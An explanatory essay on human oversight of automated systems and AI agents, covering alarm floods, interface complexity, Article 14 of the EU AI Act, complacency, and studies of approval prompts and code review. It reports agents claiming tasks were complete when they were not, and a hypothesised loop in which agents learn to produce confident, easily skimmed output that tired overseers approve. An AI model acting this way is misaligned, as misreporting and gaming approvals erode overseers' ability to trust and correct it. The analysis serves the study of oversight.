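The standard example of an alarm flood is the accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation report in 1997. A lightning storm disturbed the plant in the morning. Afterwards, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. About five hours after the disturbance, an explosion injured 26 people.

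In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have faced about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

Fewer types of alarm might not have saved the operators. They also lacked a concept that could have made sense of many alarms at once, namely that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The investigators recommended displays that give an overview of the process, including comparisons of inflow and outflow where appropriate. The false valve indication was a separate fault that would have misled the operators even with fewer alarms, but they would have had more time to notice that it didn't fit the other readings.

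### When a stored command costs more than it saves

Researchers in AI planning found that computers can also have too many commands. A planning program searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. If it stores successful sequences as macros, it can reuse them later and skip part of the search. But it then has to check which macros apply to each new problem, and these checks can take longer than the search they replace, which is known as the *utility problem*.

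Steven Minton, who studied it in the 1980s with a planner called PRODIGY, calculated the value of a stored piece of knowledge as

utility = (average savings × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

For example, a macro might save 20 seconds on the one problem in 100 to which it applies, but take half a second to check on every problem. It would save an average of 0.2 seconds per problem, so the planner would be 0.3 seconds slower overall. A hundred such macros would slow the planner by 30 seconds per problem, even though each works perfectly. PRODIGY estimated the time saved and the time spent checking, and discarded whatever took more time than it saved.

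Unlike PRODIGY, people don't check every command they know before acting. An extra command hardly burdens a practised user until it takes up space or resembles another one. Newcomers are more like PRODIGY, since they have to read past commands they don't need. McGrenere and Moore describe an experiment by Carroll and Carrithers in which beginners used a word processor with its advanced functions blocked. They finished simple tasks significantly faster, and with significantly fewer errors, than beginners who had the full version.

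Harris applied similar reasoning to the small toolbar that Office 2007 keeps visible at all times. Each icon on it makes the program seem more complex to everyone, so a command should be included only if many people use it. One proposal was to include only commands that had been in Office for at least three versions.

### Signs that there are too many

People's own reports are a poor guide to whether an interface overwhelms them. In McGrenere and Moore's study, 27.5 percent of participants agreed that the amount of stuff in Word overwhelmed them, 33.3 percent disagreed and the rest had no opinion. Yet 58.5 percent said they had a hard time finding functions they didn't use regularly. Secretaries and administrative assistants were the most satisfied group, but several of them assumed that word processors had to be that way.

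Observable signs are more reliable. Operators have too many concepts to handle if, during their normal work, they often

- cannot find the concept they need
- confuse it with another
- cannot predict what it will do.

A tester can check for all three signs by naming a result and timing how long the operator takes to find the right command, counting how often the operator picks a similar but wrong one, and asking the operator to predict what each command will do before using it. The same tests work for display items. For example, an operator who knows what "pump fault" means but takes five minutes to find it among 200 other alarms shows the first sign.

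The three signs call for different remedies. If operators can't find a command, better menus or a search box may help. If they confuse two commands, the designer can rename or remove one. Some participants in the Word study were confused because the print icon and the print command in the menu gave different results. If operators can't predict what the system will do, the number of concepts may not be the cause. Almost everyone in that study disliked Word's automatic features, and one consultant complained that each new version tried harder to guess what she would do next.

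A text box that accepts ordinary language mainly removes the first sign. *The New Era of High-Functionality Interfaces* (Lieberman, Fry and Rosenzweig, around 2014) proposes such interfaces for programs with thousands of operations. Their prototype, Roadie, controls home electronics. If the user says "I want to hear the news", Roadie lists possible goals, such as using the television or the radio, and works out the steps for each. The user no longer has to find the right buttons, but still has to know enough about the devices to judge whether the steps make sense.

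### Is there a general threshold?

No study has found a number of concepts above which operators in general stop coping, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists. McGrenere and Moore's participants recognised between 24 and 245 of Word's 265 functions. The study found no relation between whether people minded the number of functions and how many they used or knew, or their expertise with computers. With 53 participants who were not a random sample, the study could have missed a weak relation, but it would probably have revealed a sharp threshold.

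How many concepts an operator can handle also depends on how they learned them. Lieberman and colleagues point out that the first version of Photoshop was fairly simple. They think people accepted the 2014 version, whose manual had 4,032 index entries, only because its users had learned the additions gradually. A new user can therefore struggle with a vocabulary that an experienced user handles well.

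Operators can handle only a limited number of concepts together. Reasonable warning levels are about four unrelated items in working memory and about ten alarms in ten minutes, although both depend on training and on how much thought each item takes. The alarm limit depends on how long each alarm takes to handle, much as fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, depends on how long each robot needs attention. If each alarm takes two minutes to understand, an operator can handle five in ten minutes, however many the system can show.

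A large vocabulary makes oversight harder when the operator has to deal with many concepts at once. An operator can manage a system with 1,000 kinds of alarm if they come one at a time and each can be looked up, but can be overwhelmed by a system with only 50 kinds if 30 of them go off together.

### The case against simplicity

Too many concepts can overwhelm people, but Sarkar (2023) argues in *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?* that designers need not offer as few as possible in what he calls *praxisware*. This is complex software that people use intensively for years as part of their profession, such as Excel, Photoshop and AutoCAD. He thinks its users should expect to study it, as musicians study an instrument.

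He argues that the ideal of simplicity owes much to the history of the software business. Apple's ads mocked competitors' thick manuals, and many designers attributed Google's success to its plain home page. Frequent updates then made learning less worthwhile, since a feature might move or disappear the next month. Buyers now often judge a program within minutes, so a company whose product is powerful but hard to learn loses customers to one whose product looks easy. No company can escape this alone, even if most users would be better off in the long run with the harder product.

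An interface that is easy at first can also limit what people achieve later. Mathematicians once wrote their statements in ordinary sentences. Algebraic symbols took effort to learn but made some kinds of reasoning easier. Sarkar mentions a similar proposal from research on typing methods, to judge them by how fast people improve with practice and not by how well they do on the first day.

He proposes replacing simplicity with *negotiated complexity*, in which designers and practitioners would decide together, over years of use, how much learning a function is worth. Some of his evidence is weak. He takes the millions of people who follow Excel tutorial accounts on TikTok as a sign that many users want to learn, but following an account takes little effort, and he has no data on how much the followers learned. His stronger point is that people learn in different ways. Designers often assume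 that nobody reads documentation, which disadvantages people who prefer to study before they start.

Lieberman and colleagues also reject the idea that an interface must be simple to be usable, but they want AI to translate people's goals into commands so that people have less to learn. Their approach may be enough for someone who only operates the system. Sarkar's approach suits overseers better in one way, because a person who has learned a program's concepts can recognise when an agent uses them badly, but it depends on regular practice. An architect who draws in AutoCAD every day will remember the 40 commands she needs, while an operator may meet a particular alarm only once in ten years and so get little practice in responding to it.

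## What meaningful oversight requires

A person can know every concept in an interface and still be unable to oversee the system, for example because its stop button is broken. Lawmakers and philosophers have tried to define what else oversight requires. Their answers overlap, but some set conditions for the person and others for the system.

### What Article 14 asks for

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

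Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) quote the main requirements in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, from the version that the European Parliament approved. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
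- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

People overseeing a system rely on what the interface shows to notice anomalies and interpret output, and on its controls to override or stop the system. Stopping is harder to provide than it looks, because the system has to halt in a safe state. For example, an agent that moves files can stop at any moment without losing anything if it copies each file before deleting the original, but it could lose files if it deletes the originals first.

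Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. It includes one psychological bias but not exhaustion or lack of motivation, and it pairs a concrete requirement, a stop button, with a vague one, "understanding" the system's limits. It also leaves out the system's input. Someone checking loan decisions might see "reject" and a clear explanation, but not that a clerk had left the last zero off the applicant's income.

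A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Companies now have more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems. They will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

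Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but one that tidies a user's disk would not.

### Four conditions for the overseer

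Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the situation, including which risks exist and what would reduce them.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
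- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system. For a factory robot, causal power may require a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to ignore the ranking and report problems to the provider.

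A "pseudo-option" is a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection form that nobody reads. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if the overseer is reluctant to press it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn against treating a takeover button for an AI agent as proof of effective control.

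An interface can directly provide knowledge, by showing the overseer what matters, and causal power, by offering a control that works in time. It affects self-control less directly. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks self-control even with perfect displays. Intentions depend mostly on the job. A manager who has to hire the best-ranked candidates and also check the ranking for unfairness has a reason to overlook unfairness that no display will remove.

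According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible. An organisation that takes away an overseer's knowledge or causal power therefore takes away the grounds for holding that person responsible, though it may still try to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm without being able to prevent it.

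### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would change if those reasons did. Suppose a user wants to free up disk space but keep her contracts because she needs them. An agent that keeps them only because they are small files produces the right result but does not track her reason, since it would still keep them if she no longer needed them. An agent that tracked her reason would delete them in that case.

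The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. That person may not operate the system directly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) includes designers and legislators among the people whose will a system's behaviour may reflect.

An agent can track a user's reasons perfectly even when she isn't watching. An alert overseer with working controls might also catch every mistake of a system that tracks her reasons badly. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are therefore more useful for checking an oversight job, and tracking is more useful for checking whether the system needs much correction.

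Meaningful oversight also depends on which reasons a system tracks. *Proximal* reasons concern the action at hand, such as a reason to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and more remote, such as a plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still make the whole trip in a way its owner would reject.

### When nobody can approve every action

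When an agent takes long chains of actions, a person doesn't have time to approve each one. Researchers and developers therefore increasingly propose that people approve actions only at certain points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Designers can relax these approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, processing dozens of messages an hour. If she checks 40 messages an hour at 30 seconds each, that takes 20 minutes of every hour, which defeats much of the purpose of having the agent.

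Even checking every decision may not be enough. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns down mostly students. Their supervisor would object to this pattern, even though she would have approved each refusal.

Baum and colleagues propose that she set out a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It contains the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the values it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must ask her. For example, she might instruct the agent to protect her time, never send out unpublished manuscripts, give weight to supervising students, and ask her before declining the same student a second time. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

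Meaningful oversight requires software that lets users write down reasons and exceptions, compare many actions with the agenda at once, and make changes to the agenda that take effect promptly and reliably. A million machine-readable justifications would not be enough, even if each were correct, because nobody could read them.

The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues leave open how well inspection works as the number of actions grows. They also admit that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become a ritual that changes nothing. Inspection comes too late for harm that nobody can undo. The supervisor can rearrange meetings after she notices the pattern, but she cannot recall a manuscript that the agent has already sent to a competitor. For such actions, the agenda has to contain the right limit from the start.

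Whether an agenda would satisfy Article 14 is also unsettled. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Baum and colleagues think the two are compatible, because the Act requires measures suited to a system's risks and autonomy, and an agenda can specify when the agent must stop or ask. Their reading is plausible for actions that someone foresaw, but harder to accept when an overseer who is supposed to be able to override the system "in any particular situation" learns about most situations a week later.

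### Four test cases

When oversight fails, the cause may be that each command triggers too many actions or that the interface has too many concepts. One can test this by limiting each command to a single action, or by offering fewer concepts, while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the failure disappears.

A sound plan can still cause harm if one tool call has a wrong argument, which is a value the call needs, such as the name of the folder to delete. Suppose a user asks an agent to archive her photos from 2019. The agent proposes to copy them to an external drive, check the copies and delete the originals. She approves the plan, and the agent makes 300 tool calls. In one of them it enters "Photos" instead of "Photos/2019" as the folder to delete, and she loses her other photos.

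She could have rejected the plan, so she had causal power, but she did not know the argument was wrong. Tracking also failed, because the agent would have made the same call if she had wanted to delete all her photos. Zhu and Cai note that structured tool calls, which name an operation and its arguments, make automatic checks easier. But checking only the format would not have helped here, because "Photos" is a valid folder name.

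If the interface would have let her see the arguments, she missed the mistake because the command contained too many actions. She could have checked one call, but not 300. If the interface showed only the words "delete the originals", she would have missed the mistake even in a plan with a single call. Asking her to approve all 300 calls separately would not reliably fix the problem, because people often approve such requests without reading them.

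Accounts differ on whether she is responsible. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she is not responsible for a danger she had no adequate way of knowing about. Baum and colleagues hold that someone who delegates work to an agent still owes others an explanation if the agent causes harm within her role, because she could have taken precautions earlier. But she may not deserve blame. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because owing an explanation is a weaker kind of responsibility than being at fault.

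Suppose an agent permanently deletes a folder and then asks, "May I delete this folder?" The user may know exactly what was in it, but she has no causal power over the deletion. The approval prompt is a pseudo-option. If its wording suggests that the folder still exists, she also doesn't know that her answer makes no difference.

The problem was that the request came too late. There was only one action and one familiar concept, so the number of actions or concepts was not the cause. The remedy is to have software outside the agent hold back the deletion until she answers.

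The failure may also be undetectable later if the log records only that the user approved the deletion. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records need to show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. Here, the times of the deletion and the approval would be enough to show that the approval was worthless.

Suppose targeting software marks every vehicle it classifies as hostile with the same map symbol, and a weapons operator approves or rejects each strike. The operator has causal power, because no weapon fires without approval. But a tank and a wrongly classified ambulance look identical on the map, so the operator lacks the knowledge to tell a lawful strike from a mistaken one. The operator could reject every strike, but that would make the system useless.

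This can happen when each approval launches one missile at one target, so too many actions per command cannot be the general cause. The interface has too few concepts, not too many, because it merges two situations that the operator has to tell apart, much as a display that merged L1 and L3 would mislead the driver in Heymann and Degani's transmission. A camera image or a warning about uncertain classifications might help. If the symbols arrived faster than the operator could examine them, their number would be an additional problem.

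Under the tracing condition, responsibility may lie with other people, such as engineers or commanders who know how often the software mistakes ambulances for tanks and have decided that the rate is acceptable. If nobody knows the rate, the tracing condition is not met either.

Suppose the director of a drug company decides to develop a new medicine, although she could not carry out a single experiment herself. Her one command leads to an enormous number of actions, carried out by hundreds of people over several years. She can still meet every condition for meaningful oversight. She needs to know enough to reduce the risks, but not enough to do her chemists' work. She can question them, order an independent audit, have a second laboratory repeat a trial, and stop the project.

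She can't rely on what she knows if everything she hears comes from the people whose work she is judging. She would have this problem even with a single chemist running a single experiment, because it comes from the lack of an independent source, not from the number of actions or concepts.

Her company therefore shows that oversight can be meaningful even when each command leads to many actions. But she might not be able to oversee a company of AI agents in the same way. Baum and colleagues point out that managers can rely on what their staff have learned from training and working life, and can correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent has no such professional training or experience, and talking to it does not guarantee that it will behave differently. It may also matter how far a director can judge work by its results, which is the subject of a later objection.

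### Actions, plans, outcomes and standing rules

The weapons operator judges single actions, the photo owner judges a plan, and the research leader sets rules and later examines the results. An interface that is good for one of these kinds of oversight may be useless for another.

| Object of oversight | What the interface has to show | What control it has to offer | What the overseer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
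| Single action | The exact action, its arguments and whether anyone can undo it | Allow or refuse before the action happens | Harm that arises from many actions together |
| Plan | The steps and the arguments on which important consequences depend | Edit or reject the plan, and stop the agent if it departs from it | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Outcome | The state of the world afterwards, from a source other than the agent's report | Undo or repair the result, and correct later work | Good results that came from luck, and damage that appears late |
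| Standing rule | The rules in force, what the agent did under each, and patterns across actions | Add or change a rule that software enforces | Situations that nobody foresaw |

For *single actions*, the interface should ask for the overseer's attention only when the consequences are serious. A request to delete a folder should show the folder's full name and whether a copy exists. The overseer doesn't need a request each time the agent looks inside a folder, unless looking is itself sensitive, as with medical records.

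*Plans* let a person judge the order and purpose of many actions at once. But approving a plan means little if the agent can abandon it without notice, so the interface has to compare the plan with the trace and alert the overseer to differences. In the photo example, it could list the folders the agent was about to delete. This list might be only three lines long, even though the plan involved 300 calls.

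To check *outcomes*, an overseer needs evidence that the agent does not control. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents in which some reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. If an agent changes a disk, this evidence might be a comparison of the files before and after.

A result can also show that something failed without showing why. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, which showed that something was wrong. Someone had to look at the individual sales to find out that Claude had repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

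*Standing rules* can cover actions that nobody has time to review. The rule "never delete a file that exists nowhere else" would have stopped the wrong deletion in the photo example, because the agent had copied only the photos from 2019. Software outside the agent, such as the program that carries out deletions, has to enforce the rule, because an agent that misunderstands a folder name may also misunderstand a rule.

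The interface should also let the overseer test a rule on past actions before relying on it. For example, if an agent deleted 1,200 files last month, the software could show the 50 deletions that the rule would have stopped. The overseer could then review them and decide whether the rule is too strict.

Different people can do these jobs. Gaube and colleagues separate *real-time* oversight, which corrects single outputs, from *systemic* oversight, which looks for problems across many tasks and may lead to retraining or redesign. They add a layer for compliance with laws and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a developer checks whether the software's accuracy has declined over the past three months. The radiologist needs to see the scan next to the report, and the developer needs error rates over time.

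The jobs also depend on each other. A standing rule decides which actions reach the overseer as approval prompts, so if the rule omits a case, the overseer isn't asked about actions they would have refused. If the research leader's agent has to ask only before declining the same student a second time, it can decline 16 different students without asking her. She will find out only if she looks at the week's refusals grouped by who made the request.

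## How people oversee automated systems and AI agents in practice

The research leader with the correspondence agent will probably study its refusals closely in the first week. After three months without a mistake, she may only glance at them. Psychologists and engineers knew this problem from factories, power plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they still rely on operators for the tasks they do not know how to automate, above all watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

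Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and undershoots the target. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner and not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

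The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine quickly doesn't have that time. A developer who ignores an agent for two hours and then has to repair its half-finished work is in a similar position.

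Even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Another irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, which is too strong when checking a decision is easier than making it. For example, a dispatcher who could never work out the shortest route through 40 towns can still see that the computer's route leaves one out.

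*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on earlier studies and contains no new experiment. Some of its points have very little evidence behind them, such as the example of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Bainbridge's warning about training has become more relevant with time. Operators in 1983 had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have them. Many programmers who supervise AI agents today likewise learned to judge code by writing it.

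### Complacency

Researchers call operators *complacent* if they monitor an automated system less often than they should and the work suffers as a result. According to the research summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment that varied reliability, people noticed more failures when the automation failed more often, but even then they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand.

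Complacency is related to automation bias. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and, according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, concluded that attention plays a central role in both, because the person doesn't monitor the machine enough. Both tend to increase under high workload, when people often consciously decide to rely on automation they know is imperfect.

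Deciding how often an operator should check an automated system is difficult. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. Running continuously, such a system would average more than 1,100 years between failures, so an operator who expects never to see one will usually be right.

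The right amount of checking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is wrong and checking an action takes 30 seconds. Finding one mistake then takes more than eight hours on average. If the mistake would take an hour to repair, checking every action is a waste of time, and a user who doesn't do it isn't complacent. Spending those eight hours is worthwhile if the mistake would destroy a year of work.

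### Better routine work, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the *degree of automation*. The degree is higher when a machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it. For example, a machine that chooses and carries out actions has a higher degree of automation than one that only gathers information.

A meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation clearly improved performance while the automation worked, and somewhat reduced people's workload. But people understood the situation less well, and they performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation selected actions as well as helping people analyse information. AI agents also select actions, but the meta-analysis predates them, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is for them.

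An organisation can gain from automation even while its overseers get worse at handling failures. If a machine saves one minute on each of 1,000 routine jobs, it saves almost 17 hours. If people then need ten hours longer to recover from the one job that fails, the organisation still saves about seven hours overall. Its average results would not show that its overseers had become worse at handling failures, and recovering from the next one might take far more than ten extra hours.

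### From approving to interrupting

Programmers can oversee an AI agent by approving each action in advance, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code do each:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
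| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when needed. The company concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight.

The figures fit that interpretation, but people interrupt for many reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that 32 percent were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt only about 3 percent of turns to add context or correct something. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which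 need more human input regardless of how closely anyone watches.

The figures also do not prove that experience makes people trust the agent more. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

Claude also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help an inattentive user only when the agent recognises a problem, so they would not prevent it from deleting the wrong folder if it was confident that it had the right one.

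Anthropic examined almost a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. People had some involvement in 87 percent of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. The involvement rates don't show whether anyone was paying attention when those actions happened.

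### What a high approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve nearly everything it asks permission to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users accepted 97 percent in August.

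A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user reads them all, while a careless one rejects 30 at random:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 (the most likely result) |
| Harmless requests rejected | 20 | 30 |
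| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous and what share of those each user rejected. It would also help to know how long each user took to respond. Someone who approves a 200-word script in half a second cannot have read it, though someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

The approval rate also leaves out everything users allowed in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Two users can therefore both approve 97 percent of their prompts even if one sees every command and the other only a few.

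Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single actions. That may be true, but plans also contain more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers a different design, while hardly anyone cares how an agent lists the files in a folder.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the command, so approving it did no damage.

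Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. They caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. *Auto mode*, in which a second AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

The testers added almost nothing to auto mode's automatic check. Auto mode stopped 937 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

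This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the testers should have rejected every planted command. But they may have been careless because they worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The drop from 17 to 5 percent could partly reflect differences between people if those who clicked through prompts fastest were also more likely to see the dangerous one late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the dangerous prompt's position at random. It also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans.

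The company's second comparison is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for work on important systems, those sessions had more opportunities for serious harm. In addition, an AI model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

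The experiment with testers covers one kind of oversight, the approval of single commands in a long series. It gives little evidence of how well people judge a plan or a finished result. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

People who review finished code see the result of many actions at once. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten *pull requests* by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, send back for changes or just comment on. The data covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

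The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Between the two halves, the share of approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. They also sorted all reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last.

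In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The typical size of an agent's change also stayed about the same, so agents' code had not become easier to review by getting shorter.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is *habituation*, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But this would also happen with careful reviewers if the agents' code had improved, because someone who finds fewer problems approves more often and has less to comment on.

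They also found that approval was linked more closely to a reviewer's experience than to the date. Better agents should have affected all reviewers at about the same time, so this is some evidence that improved code isn't the whole explanation. However, each reviewer's experience grows over time, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, experience and date are hard to separate.

The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This is mostly useful as a warning about time measurements, because it includes the hours when nobody was looking at the request. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, approving more of it was reasonable.

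### Too much to check

Some overseers try to check everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four small groups of experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests. There were two exercises with 41 answers each, so checking them all left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants still went through the tests one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

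Others preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some picked the tests that were easiest and most enjoyable to check, but the AI may well make its worst mistakes on long, confused answers, which few people would enjoy checking. The workshops were about how experts experience the job and what they want from an interface, so these preferences do not show which method catches the most errors.

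Records of what AI agents do can be far larger. The agents in METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost 200 hours.

### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They take the position that current ways of building and using agents make effective human oversight harder, and that overseeing these systems wears down the abilities a person needs for it. Their argument has roughly four steps:

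1. Agents produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than their users can follow.
2. Users respond with shortcuts and quick approvals.
3. Because agents do the work, users get less practice at it and become worse at judging it.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

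The paper contains no new data, and the evidence it cites supports the first two steps most directly. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment also support the second step.

For the third step, much of the evidence comes from other activities. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The finding may be relevant to how people learn and think, but the participants weren't overseeing an agent, and the study didn't test whether they had become worse at finding errors. Showing such a decline would require testing the same overseers before and after months of work with agents, ideally alongside similar people who had worked without them.

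The fourth step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" feedback loop. They support it with findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Training on hurried approvals would plausibly have a similar effect, but they don't describe an agent in which anyone has observed the whole loop.

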